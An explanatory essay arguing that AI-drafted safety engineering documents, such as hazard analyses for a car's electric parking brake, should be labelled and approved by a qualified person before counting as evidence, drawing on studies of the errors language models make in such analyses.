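# Why AI-drafted safety documents must be labelled and checked by a qualified person before they count as evidence

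## The rule and the safety documents it applies to

Safety engineering deals with how a product could injure people and what its makers do to prevent it. It applies to cars, aircraft, industrial machinery, medical devices and anything else whose failure can kill. Safety engineers mostly produce documents: tables of things that could go wrong, requirements meant to stop them, tests, and an argument that the finished product is safe enough to use.

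Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can draft all of these. Thomas and Wagner (2026) write in *Culture Clashes* that using them for almost every task in engineering a safety-critical system is possible and attractive, but warn that the models are still prone to errors and that their output may not be good enough for such systems.

One response is a rule that an AI-drafted safety document counts as evidence only after it has been labelled as AI-drafted and a qualified person has checked it and approved it under their own name.

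### What safety engineers write

A safety artifact is any document or data item that engineers produce in safety work. In a car project, an early and important one is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, combine each malfunction with the driving situations in which it might matter, and rate the risk of each combination. The risk can depend heavily on the situation. YanZhi Automotive (2021) writes in *EPB Function Safety Note (20) Conclusion* that a parking brake that clamps by mistake could kill someone on a highway but poses no risk of casualties below 10 km/h.

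The result is a long table. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 rows from industrial car projects, written by certified safety engineers in structured workshops and reviewed by colleagues. Each row holds the hazardous event, the people at risk, three risk ratings, a safety goal (a top-level requirement, such as preventing unintended braking) and how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. Companies keep these tables confidential, so outsiders rarely see them. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is an exception, and includes the whole HARA for a driverless vehicle that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways.

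Other analyses look for causes. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer works from the bottom up, listing how each function or part could fail and tracing what each failure would do to the whole vehicle. A fault tree works from the top down, starting with one unwanted event and branching into the combinations of faults that could produce it. If the engineers know how often the parts fail, they can use the tree to calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

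In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method, the analyst treats the product and its user as controllers that issue commands, and looks for commands that would be dangerous if they came too late, lasted too long or never came. This can reveal possible accidents in which no part breaks. 宮崎 and 岡田 (2017) report in *STAMP/STPAの自動車向け活用ガイド* that a Japanese industry group tried STPA on a fictional electric parking brake and found hazards that the team had missed at the start. In one, the brake releases late as the car pulls away, the driver presses the accelerator harder to compensate, and the car lurches forward.

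Engineers derive requirements from the analyses, and then tests from the requirements. This takes a lot of writing, and they would understandably like help with it. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) considered 201 driving situations for one ordinary type of braking system. They identified 159 unsafe control actions and ended with eight safety goals and 198 requirements. They noted that their test scenarios were a small fraction of what a manufacturer might need.

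The last document, the safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. It draws on all the others.

Designers build to the requirements in these documents. Assessors read the documents to judge whether the project did its safety work properly, and regulators may do the same before an aircraft flies or a medical device goes on sale. They do not usually repeat the hazard analysis, so a wrong entry in an early table can pass into the requirements and then the tests without making the documents look inconsistent.

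### Standards and integrity levels

A safety standard sets out which safety work a project must do and how to document it. For electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, the standard is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of those systems. Its scope statement excludes fire, electric shock and similar hazards unless a malfunction directly causes them. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and IEC 62304 covers medical software.

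Standards set how carefully each component must be developed according to its risk, because developing every component with the greatest possible care is impractical. The required degree of care is called an integrity level. Cars use the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Below A is QM, for "quality management", where the company's normal development process is enough. Aviation uses software levels A to E, with A the most demanding.

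An ASIL specifies how rigorously designers must address a hazard, and the safety goal and the requirements under it inherit that ASIL. It does not measure how bad an accident would be. Becker and colleagues point out that a hazard that could kill may still get ASIL A or QM if the dangerous situation is rare enough or people can easily escape it.

### One row for a parking brake

Suppose an engineer asks a language model to draft a HARA row for an electric parking brake, in which a motor applies the brake instead of a hand lever. The hazardous event is "unintended release on a slope", and the gearbox is not holding the car. The model proposes severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C2.

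Severity is how badly the accident would injure people, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones with survival uncertain). Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in the situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E0 to E4. It does not include how often the brake itself fails. Controllability is whether the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

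The engineer then looks up the ASIL for these three ratings in a table in ISO 26262, which Becker and colleagues reproduce from the 2011 edition. At the highest severity (S3) and exposure (E4), a rating of C1 gives ASIL B, C2 gives ASIL C and C3 gives ASIL D. Each step down in exposure lowers the result by one letter, and any result below A is QM.

The model's row is therefore ASIL C. Adding the three digits also gives the correct rating for every entry in the full table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Here, 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

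The engineer reads the row and notices that it seems to assume a driver is in the car. C2 is reasonable in that case, since the driver could normally stop the car with the brake pedal. But people set a parking brake so they can get out and walk away, leaving nobody inside to stop the car. The engineer therefore changes C2 to C3, which raises the total to 10 and makes the row ASIL D.

An empty driver's seat does not by itself determine the controllability rating, because ISO 26262 counts the reactions of everyone involved, including people outside the vehicle. In one scenario in the HARA by Stolte and colleagues, the driverless vehicle rolls away on a slope with nobody aboard and drifts from the hard shoulder into the right-hand lane. They rated this C1 where approaching car drivers could plainly see the vehicle, and C2 where a lorry hid it from the driver of the lorry behind. Both cases came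 out as ASIL B, because the vehicle drifts sideways at only about 0.4 metres per second and traffic can brake or steer around it.

So the engineer also needs a reason why bystanders could not save themselves. On a street with a 15 per cent slope, a car rolling freely towards people on the pavement at the bottom covers 30 metres in about six and a half seconds and reaches a little over 30 km/h. With its engine off, the car makes little noise, and a pedestrian facing the other way or a child in a pushchair has no real chance of getting clear. Stolte and colleagues used C3 for people sitting in a stopped vehicle with the driverless one rolling towards them, although that row stayed at QM because they expected no injuries at such a low speed.

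These ratings are illustrative. Another team might argue for E3 in a flat country, or want measurements before accepting C3. Competent people disagree about such ratings. In the NHTSA study, one analyst gave C2 and another C3 to a car accelerating unintentionally at high speed in heavy traffic, and they never reached consensus. The engineer's row matters because it contains a judgement and a reason that someone else can challenge. The mistake in the draft is easy to miss because the draft would have been fine for a situation with a driver in the car. A full HARA would have a row for each situation, and the worst rating would decide the ASIL for the hazard.

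The hazard is also plausible. HELLA's *Volvo different models*, a notice for repair workshops, covers several Volvo models from 2011 to 2015 whose electronic parking brake may release by itself after the driver starts the engine and puts the car in gear. Faulty software may be the cause.

### What the rule asks for

Until someone approves it, the model's row is an AI draft, meaning a safety artifact, or part of one, that an AI system has proposed. The rule has three parts:

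1. **Label the draft.** Whoever puts the row into the HARA table marks it as AI-drafted, so that the next reader knows a model proposed S3, E4 and C2.
2. **Have a qualified person check it.** Someone who understands both the brake and the method compares the row with the design and the driving situations, and corrects it. This is the step at which C2 becomes C3.
3. **Record that person's approval.** The checker's name goes on record together with the decision to accept the corrected row for use.

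Engineers make mistakes too, and safety standards already call for reviews of their work. One reason to treat AI drafts differently is that when a colleague's name is on a row, the reviewer assumes the colleague thought about controllability and can explain the choice of C2. If the colleague pasted the row from a language model without much thought, the reviewer is unknowingly the first person to consider the question. A label corrects that assumption but doesn't fix errors in the row, so someone still has to check it. The approval also has to be recorded, because otherwise nobody opening the table a year later could tell whether the check happened.

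The rule only sets when a row may begin to count in an argument about safety. It doesn't forbid AI drafting, guarantee that an approved row is true, or establish what makes a row evidence for a particular claim.

The rule also covers only AI that helps write documents, not AI that is a working part of a product, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. If that network makes a mistake on the road, the car may hit someone within seconds, and engineers have to show that the network itself is safe enough. A model that drafts a HARA does not run in the car. Its mistakes can cause harm only if people act on them, for example by accepting ASIL C where D was right and then developing the brake's software with less rigour than the hazard requires. People therefore have time to catch a mistake, but there may be no visible failure to alert them to it.

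### Drafting tools already in use

Two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation, have built assistants for this kind of work. LASAR, from its institute for experimental software engineering (IESE), handles a task similar to the parking-brake example. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety*, a language model first sorts a catalogue of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and engineers check that it hasn't excluded anything important. For a given hazard and situation, the model then proposes ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, with reasons and real-world examples. Engineers "review, modify, or approve" the proposals, and the tool enters the results in the HARA table.

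The other assistant, AS-PHALT, comes from the institute for cognitive systems and is aimed at settings such as heavy machinery and workspaces that people share with robots. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* explains that its developers did not just ask a chatbot for a list because the answers vary in structure and are hard for engineers to review or trace to the inputs. AS-PHALT instead works in steps. The engineer briefly describes the system, the tool derives requirements from the description, and the engineer corrects them before the tool proposes hazards. The engineer then removes duplicate and irrelevant hazards before the tool suggests risk ratings and calculates a safety integrity level, the general-industry counterpart of an ASIL.

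Fraunhofer IESE reports that engineers using this approach felt more confident in the quality of their HARA, but its page gives no figures and is partly an invitation to companies to become partners. SafeTRANS's abstract *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, which covers AS-PHALT and a sister tool, describes one limited manufacturing case. There, the structured approach identified hazards better than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than the usual workshops, but its list was less complete than the one experts made on their own. For car HARAs, Wu and colleagues found that controllability, the rating at issue in the parking-brake row, was a main source of model errors in risk assessment.

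Both assistants include a check by an engineer in the workflow, and LASAR has an approval step. But neither institute describes a label that stays with a rating after the engineer accepts it, so someone who later sees a C2 rating in a LASAR table might be unable to tell whether an engineer or the model first proposed it.

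## When a safety document counts as evidence

McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, a NASA memorandum, that something can be evidence only of a claim, not by itself. Engineers, however, often call a hazard table or a test report "evidence" as though that were a property of the document.

McCardel and colleagues give the example of a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. The rock may be evidence that a rock broke the window or that a rock scratched the floor, depending on which of these someone is trying to explain. They write X for whatever someone presents as evidence and Y for the claim it supports, and they state both as sentences that can be true or false. "There is a rock on the floor" is such a sentence, but a photograph of a rock is not. *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (Sun and Kelly, 2012)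 similarly separates source data from the "evidence assertions" that people draw from it.

Evidence is a premise in an argument for a conclusion, and it is rarely enough on its own. For example, a rock on the floor is evidence that a rock broke the window only if it was not there before the window broke. Two people can agree that there is a rock on the floor and still disagree about whether it is evidence, because only one of them believes this background premise.

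McCardel and colleagues suggest finding an argument's background premises by imagining a smart, well-informed opponent who accepts the stated premise but denies the conclusion, and asking what that opponent might believe. In their example, the premise is that someone conducted an aircraft hazard assessment, and the conclusion is that the assessment identified the aircraft's hazards and described them adequately. An opponent could object that the staff were inexperienced, that the design changed afterwards, or that pilots would not react to a failure as the analysts assumed. The argument therefore needs premises that rule out these objections, and even then its conclusion is only "very likely".

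Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) go further in *Assurance 2.0*, arguing that the premises should guarantee the conclusion wherever possible, so that no doubts are hidden. McCardel and colleagues think a premise strong enough to do that would nearly always claim too much, for example that any hazard assessment finds every hazard. On both views, engineers have to write down their assumptions. For unfinished arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported claim to mark where something is missing. An AI-drafted table could be included in a safety case in the same way, marked as unsupported until someone checks it.

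### The parking-brake row as an argument

Graydon and Holloway (2015) pointed out in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass* that safety engineers seem to use "evidence" for three things: a process of finding something out, the information that comes from it, and a document. For a HARA row, the process is people thinking through how the brake could release and who could stop the car. The information is what they conclude, for instance that nobody could stop it, and the document is the row that records this conclusion.

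Readers normally take the row as a sign that its author did this thinking, but a language model can produce the same document without anyone having done it.

The effect is easier to see when the parking-brake row is written as an argument in McCardel and colleagues' format. B stands for a background premise.

- **X:** The table lists these hazards with these ratings.
- **B1:** The author knew the vehicle and how people use it.
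- **B2:** The author looked for hazards and situations missing from the table.
- **B3:** The author applied the rating rules of ISO 26262 to each situation.
- **B4:** The design has not changed since.
- **Therefore, likely, Y:** These are the brake's hazards, and their ratings are correct.

Anyone can confirm X by opening the table, and B4 doesn't depend on who wrote the row either. But if a language model wrote the row and nobody checked it, the team has no good reason to assert any of the other three premises.

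The model may know little about the vehicle beyond what the engineer typed in, and engineers don't always write down obvious facts, such as that drivers get out of parked cars. A model asked for hazards will produce a list, but a finished list doesn't show that anyone searched for hazards it left out. Whether the model followed the rating rules is harder to judge, since its C2 rating fitted them for an occupied car but not for an empty one.

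All three premises could still be true of a particular draft, for example if the engineer supplied excellent design documents and the model used them well. But a safety argument needs premises that someone has grounds to believe, and the row doesn't provide those grounds.

A check can supply these premises, with the checker taking the author's place in B1 to B3. But confirming that the three ratings add up to ASIL C supports none of them. Comparing each row with the rating rules supports B3 but not B2, because the rows don't show what is missing from the table. To support B2, the checker has to go back to the design and the driving situations and look for hazards from scratch.

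Graydon and Holloway noted that a more detailed argument could replace any item of evidence, so someone could ask for proof of the checker's competence, and then for proof of that proof. They observed that the law handles this problem with practical rules. The rule for AI drafts similarly sets the point at which people doing safety work may stop asking for proof and rely on a row.

### The argument for the rule

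The case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. AI drafts contain errors that matter.
2. A reader cannot see these errors from the text alone.
3. A competent check supplies the premises that the draft lacks.
4. Someone must answer for the result.

An error matters if it could change what engineers build or test, as the brake's C2 could. A clumsy sentence usually doesn't matter in this sense. Refuting the first premise would require showing that a model working on real, unfamiliar products makes errors that matter no more often than engineers do in work that has passed review. Reproducing published examples would not be enough, because the model may have been trained on them. Graydon and Lehman (2025) raise this objection in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a NASA survey.

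The second premise is that a well-written row can still contain faulty reasoning. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes a common failing of machine-generated safety and security arguments as "syntactically valid but semantically unsound", meaning that they have the correct form but their reasoning is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a way to express the problem. They say that good evidence must discriminate between a claim and its opposite, and one measure they discuss is

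(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result near zero means the evidence is almost no help in deciding whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a row's ratings are right, and the evidence is that the row looks complete and gives a plausible reason. If a model writes such rows 99 per cent of the time whether the ratings are right or wrong, the result is exactly zero.

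Suppose the evidence is an engineer's approval. If the engineer approves 95 per cent of correct rows and 20 per cent of wrong ones, the measure is 0.75 / 1.15, or about 0.65. If the engineer approves 95 per cent of both, it is zero. These percentages are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high", but the calculation shows that an approval is useful evidence only if the approver would probably have rejected a wrong row.

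The second premise would be false if wrong rows could be reliably recognized, for example if a model's stated confidence always dropped when its ratings were wrong. Signs of who wrote the text would not be enough, because knowing that a model wrote the row doesn't show whether C2 is right. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that people may find it difficult to tell human-written and model-written assurance cases apart. It also shows a model-written case whose claims link together in a different pattern from the human one, which software might be able to detect.

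Researchers could test the third premise by planting errors in AI drafts and counting how many of them qualified reviewers find. If reviewers approved wrong rows about as often as right ones, the premise would be false, regardless of the reviewers' experience. The premise would need to be narrowed if something other than a person could do the check, as machine-checked proofs do for some mathematical claims about software.

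To answer for a row, a person must be able to explain it to an assessor, correct it when someone finds a fault, and take the blame for approving it carelessly. A model can generate an explanation on request, but the explanation may have little to do with how the rating was produced, and the model faces no consequences if the rating is wrong. This last premise is partly about responsibility, so an experiment alone couldn't refute it. A critic would need to show that people would take as much care and errors would be as easy to trace under some other arrangement, such as one in which the company answers for every table and no individual signs.

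The consequences of a false premise depend on which one is false. If AI drafts rarely contained serious errors, or if readers could spot them at a glance, the rule would mostly waste engineers' time. If checks didn't catch errors, the rule could do harm, because an approved draft would look more trustworthy than it was. Engineers would then need a better check, or would have to keep AI drafts out of safety arguments. If no particular person needed to answer for the result, the rule could drop the signature but keep the label and the check.

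### Four hard cases

Suppose a language model writes a test script for the brake. The script commands the brake to clamp on a tilted test bench, waits ten minutes and prints "PASS". Engineers run it on real hardware. The resulting log records a real event, so it isn't an AI draft, and it is good evidence that the script ran and printed "PASS".

The log from an AI-written test script may not be evidence that the brake holds on a slope. Bloomfield and Rushby say a sound test rests on three claims: the means of judging the results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. The first two depend on what the model wrote. If the script only confirms that the controller sent the clamp command, it will print "PASS" even when the brake slips. So a qualified person has to check the script before anyone uses the log to support a claim about the brake.

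An AI summary of real test data is easy to mistake for the data itself. For example, a brake might clamp too slowly in three of 400 real tests, each time at −30 °C. A model could summarise the results as "the brake clamped in time under normal conditions". That sentence is defensible, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the brake was slow in the cold. The summary is a new statement, and it can be inaccurate even though the tests really happened.

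An AI model can change the meaning of a claim when it restates it. In an experiment described in his slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) used Gemini Pro, a Google model, to turn 285 real claims from assurance cases into short logical statements and then back into English. In 36 of them, about 13 per cent, the meaning changed or got lost. One claim about "internal and external non-nominal conditions" lost the words "internal and external". Reducing a claim to subject, verb and object is harsher than ordinary summarising, and newer models may do better, so the 13 per cent is not an error rate for summaries.

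Bloomfield also warned that translating back could hide a mistake. If the model recorded a threat assessment as adequate when the original only meant that someone had performed it, the English version would repeat "adequate" and look consistent. A person checking a summary should therefore compare it with the test data, and the safety case should cite the data as well.

A table written by a model doesn't count as evidence until someone has checked it, even if it is completely correct. The rule looks least reasonable in this case, because the brake is exactly as safe as it would be if someone had checked the table and changed nothing. *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism* (Chen, 2025), another NASA memorandum, helps explain the rule. It argues that to know something is safe, a person must rule out the relevant ways in which it might not be, and that a safety engineer has more of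 these to rule out than a car buyer does. For the brake, one relevant possibility is that the model assumed a driver in the seat. Until someone has ruled that out, the team doesn't know that the table is right, even if it is.

The rule will therefore hold back some correct work, which is a real drawback. A team might try to avoid this by pointing to the model's record, say 500 correct rows for similar brakes. That record could be reasonable support, but it is a separate piece of evidence with its own background premises: that the earlier brakes were similar, that the model hasn't changed, and that someone competent established that those 500 rows were correct.

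A signed table can also be wrong. If the engineer had left the brake at C2 and approved the row, it would have met all three requirements of the rule. On McCardel and colleagues' account, true premises make the conclusion only "likely", so it can still be false. But it matters whether the engineer checked the row. A careful check that missed the empty seat would still have made B1 to B3 at least roughly true, even though the argument misled people. Signing the row without reading it would not have made them any truer.

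Bloomfield and Rushby have terms for the ways an argument can fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a test in which an empty car rolls away and nobody nearby can stop it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that the engineer approved 300 rows in ten minutes. In either case, the row should stop counting as evidence until someone has dealt with the problem, even though it is still signed.

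### Tables written by people

A table written by an engineer needs B1 to B3 just as much as one drafted by AI. McCardel and colleagues' aircraft example doesn't involve AI, and Sun (2012) complained in her thesis, *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence*, that safety cases often relied on complicated safety models with too little guidance on how to evaluate them.

The difference is how much the author's identity supports those premises. A company can show that an engineer had the right training, worked on the vehicle and attended the hazard workshop, and an assessor can ask the engineer why the row is rated C3. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that a reviewer who trusts the people behind an assurance case may accept a claim without asking for further documents. Reviewers often rely on that trust to get from X to Y without anyone mentioning it.

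Writing the row also gives the engineer a chance to notice the empty seat. Bloomfield thinks that people come to understand the system through some of the struggle of producing a safety case, and that anyone who sees the case as merely a document will automate it differently. Graydon and Lehman say that thinking is the hard part and that "you can't automate it away".

Still, the objection is partly right. An engineer who copies last year's HARA and changes the name of the car has also skipped the process, and B1 to B3 are then no better supported than if a language model had written the document. A company that labels AI drafts for this reason should want to know about copied rows too. There may also be tasks on which a good model deserves more trust than a tired engineer working outside their field. The argument for treating AI drafts separately is that AI authorship gives so little support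 to B1 to B3, and that a model can fill a table with hundreds of plausible rows in less time than a workshop takes to discuss the first few.

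## What AI-drafted safety analyses get wrong

The argument for the rule starts from the premise that AI drafts contain errors that could change what engineers build or test. Researchers have looked for such errors by giving language models safety tasks and either comparing the results with experts' work or asking experts to judge them.

AI-drafted safety analyses have contained four kinds of error. A wrong entry is a statement that is false or doesn't belong in the analysis, such as a hazard that could never occur. An invented source or dependency is a reference to something that doesn't exist, such as a sensor the car does not have. A wrong rating is an incorrect classification, such as a controllability rating of C2 that should be C3. An omission is something missing from the draft, such as a row for a parked car with nobody inside.

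### Wrong ratings

Wu and colleagues used 1,000 of the 3,000 industrial HARA rows in SAFARI to test nine language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All the rows concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. For each row, each model received eleven facts, such as the road layout, the weather, the speeds and whether anyone was in the driver's seat. It also received three finished rows as examples.

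The researchers scored the ratings with macro-F1. For each possible rating, such as C2, this measure combines the share of the model's C2s that were right with the share of the engineers' C2s that the model found. It then averages the results across all ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1.

The baseline for comparison is a few simple rules that rate a row without a language model. For controllability, the rules give C2 if the driver's seat is empty or the other road user is closer than a safe distance, and C0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows how many of the 18 combinations of model and prompt scored worse than these rules.

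| Rating | Best model | Simple rules | Combinations that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 scored best on severity, controllability and ASIL, but its ASIL matched the engineers' in only 41.5 per cent of rows. The controllability rules can never produce C1 or C3, but they still did better than most of the models.

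Some errors made a hazard look worse than it was. In one example, a car is slowing at 40 km/h as someone crosses the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought there was a realistic chance of avoiding an accident and chose C1, which gives ASIL B. A model chose C3, which gives ASIL D. A company that accepted the model's rating would waste effort, but the car would probably be no less safe.

Rating a hazard too low is more dangerous than rating it too high. Across the nine models, 14.9 per cent of the rows that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C were rated QM, so the company would have developed those functions with its normal process. For rows at ASIL C, the highest level in SAFARI, the figure was 10.8 per cent.

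Wu and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, a common way to get better results. The share of ASIL A to C rows that came out as QM rose to 41.0 per cent, and to 39.2 per cent for ASIL C rows alone.

Yet one model, Qwen3.5-122B, matched the engineers' ASIL 53.3 per cent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, up from 23.7 per cent when it didn't. This was the best accuracy of any combination. Accuracy probably rose because QM, the rating below the lowest ASIL, is common in the data, so a model that chooses QM more often gets more rows right overall while missing more of the serious hazards. A company that picked a drafting tool by overall accuracy could easily pick the wrong one.

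Competent engineers disagree about ratings too, so some of these "errors" may be defensible. But the two analysts in the NHTSA study who couldn't agree between C2 and C3 were only one step apart. Turning ASIL C into QM is much harder to explain as a difference of opinion, because the ratings in an ASIL C row add up to 9 and QM requires a total of 6 or less. To get there, a model has to rate the row three steps too low in total or give one of the ratings a zero, for example by deciding that drivers can generally control the situation.

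### Wrong entries

Wu and colleagues also used another language model to score the models' wording from 0 to 1. With three example rows in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk, but the best score was 0.557 for the safety goal and only 0.200 for describing how the malfunction leads to an accident in the given situation. The 0.200 score is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that models generally do well at writing hazardous events.

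The judge may have been too strict. Certified engineers rated 180 of the same outputs, and their scores correlated well with the judge's, so they mostly agreed with the judge about which outputs were better. But the judge could still have given lower marks throughout.

Clearer evidence of wrong entries comes from the process industry. Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a diagram of the plant and asks what would happen at each point if, say, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts.

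All four worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts', but only 19 to 37 per cent of their accident scenarios were valid. A reader who judged them by their resemblance to a good HAZOP would therefore have accepted many invalid scenarios. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, and fewer than 13 of those would have been valid even at the highest rate. The protective measures that the models proposed were also mostly procedures, with little variety.

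An entry can also be true but wrong for the method. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse how operators of a nuclear power station might fail to deal with a burst tube in a steam generator. The model first wrote a simple and a complicated version of the accident, then analysed both with a method from the US nuclear regulator. Two experts in that method reviewed the analysis.

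Hildebrandt and Arigi found the scenarios technically coherent, and the experts said that the six operator failures in the analysis were "not incorrect". But the model listed cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate tasks, although operators alternate between them and each affects the other. Calculating the probability of failure as though the two were independent could give a wrong result. The model also mixed in terms from other methods, and named the "dominant" failures without having calculated any probabilities.

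This was one analysis by one model, and Hildebrandt and Arigi didn't ask a human analyst to do the same task. It's still useful evidence because the reviewers knew the method well enough to see problems that a nuclear engineer without that training might have missed.

Sometimes a model gets the subject wrong. Graydon and Lehman searched Google for safety cases for "PES", which in their field stands for programmable electronic systems. The AI-generated summary defined PES as personal protective equipment, and went from a reasonable outline of a safety case to advice about masks and gloves. An engineer would notice this error immediately. The invalid HAZOP scenarios are more worrying because they were about the right plant, which makes their errors harder to notice.

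### Invented sources and dependencies

An AI model can invent a fact to support a safety claim that has no other support. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks a model whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model answers that it is, because infrared sensors let the car see in the dark, but the car has no infrared sensors.

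A larger test of such inventions involved AUTOSAR, a standard software architecture for cars. AUTOSAR divides the basic software into modules, such as a watchdog manager that checks whether other programs are running on time. A fault in one module can spread to any module that depends on it, so engineers need to know the dependencies before writing a failure table.

Hammad, Moro and Taher (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis*, built a tool that drafts these failure tables. They tested it on 15 modules with 95 documented dependencies between them, using the language model Qwen3-30B in three ways:

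- **From memory:** The model had no access to the specifications. It listed 122 dependencies, of which 89 (73 per cent) were invented, and missed 62 of the 95 real ones.
- **With an ordinary search:** The tool gave the model passages from the specifications that seemed relevant. The model invented nothing but missed 54 dependencies, often because the search had found a module with a similar name.
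- **With the full tool:** The search returned only passages about the exact module, and software checked the model's answer against the specifications. The tool found all 95 dependencies and invented none.

The same model went from mostly wrong to a perfect score because of the documents and software used with it, so a general error rate for AI drafts wouldn't mean much.

The perfect score needs qualification. The researchers drew up the list of 95 from the same AUTOSAR documents that the tool searches, and they had written explicit rules to capture two of the dependencies. They also scored only the dependencies and relied on an informal review of the failure tables by three safety engineers at a supplier, who found the tables useful as first drafts but thought some severity ratings slightly too high.

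Checking a draft against a specification works less well when the draft combines real facts that don't belong together. Hildebrandt and Arigi gave Claude no information about a particular power station, so it made one up from its training data. They noticed that two of the station's figures, the pressure at which emergency cooling starts and the pressure at which the main steam lines close, might come from different plant designs. Each figure could be correct for some real power station, so a reviewer who looked them up one at a time might find nothing wrong.

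### Omissions

The three engineers who reviewed the AUTOSAR tables noticed that some dependencies were missing, such as those between modules that share a region of memory. The specifications don't list these as dependencies, so they weren't among the 95, and leaving them out didn't lower the tool's score.

Hammad and colleagues accept this trade-off, arguing that it is better to miss some dependencies than to invent any, because false positives do more harm than false negatives in safety-critical systems. This seems doubtful, because an engineer can check an invented dependency against the specification and delete it, though this takes time. If a real dependency is missing, the table gives the engineer nothing to check, and the fault it would have revealed may stay in the car.

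Omissions are also the hardest errors to measure, because counting them would require a complete list of hazards, and nobody has one for a real product. Researchers instead compare the model's output with a list written by experts, but experts miss hazards too. The Japanese group that tried STPA on a parking brake found hazards its own team had first overlooked. A model that missed the same hazards would have received a perfect score against the team's first list.

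Checking an AI draft against an incomplete analysis can also make valid entries look wrong. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, used ChatGPT for risk analyses of four kinds of machinery, including motorised gates and weaving machines, and compared the results with existing analyses. ChatGPT included scenarios missing from the existing analyses. A strict comparison would count these as errors, but Iyenghar considered them an improvement. Only someone who understands the machine can decide whether such additions are errors or improvements.

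Reviewers can estimate how many hazards have been missed without a complete list, the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose two engineers separately list hazards for the parking brake. Each finds 20, and 16 are on both lists, so together they have 24. The second engineer found 16 of the first one's 20, or 80 per cent. If the second engineer's 20 are also 80 per cent of all the hazards, there are 25 altogether, and one is on neither list.

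But this assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both engineers will probably find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, so the true number of omissions is likely to be higher. Two language models trained on much the same text may overlap even more in what they miss.

Obscure hazards can matter the most. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and lists missed rare hazards among the recurring problems, along with duplicate entries and unstated assumptions. Its example is an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream. Besides broken parts, an analyst has to consider a nurse entering the wrong dose under time pressure, a misleading alarm, or a patient who is unusually sensitive to the drug.

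Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a system that stores each AI-drafted statement with its sources, its assumptions and the result of an expert's review. They plan to test it on medical devices whose documents are not public and compare the results with experts' reference analyses. Using private documents would prevent a model from reproducing a published answer, though the experts' analyses could still be incomplete.

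Wu and colleagues found a smaller kind of omission in SAFARI, where models described the right accident but left out details that affect the rating. In one row, the engineers described the car going downhill, 33 metres behind another vehicle. The model's version had a straight road and didn't mention the distance. The scenario printed in the paper includes the distance but not the slope, so it is unclear whether the model was given the slope.

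SAFARI can't show how often a model would miss a whole row, because each question already describes the situation. One of the eleven facts given is whether anyone is in the driver's seat. In the parking-brake example, the model left out the case where that seat is empty. SAFARI tests whether a model can rate a situation it is given, which is easier than identifying the situation in the first place.

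### Tests on safety arguments

The evidence is thinner for safety cases. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works that proposed using language models for them, and only eight described a study of how well the models performed.

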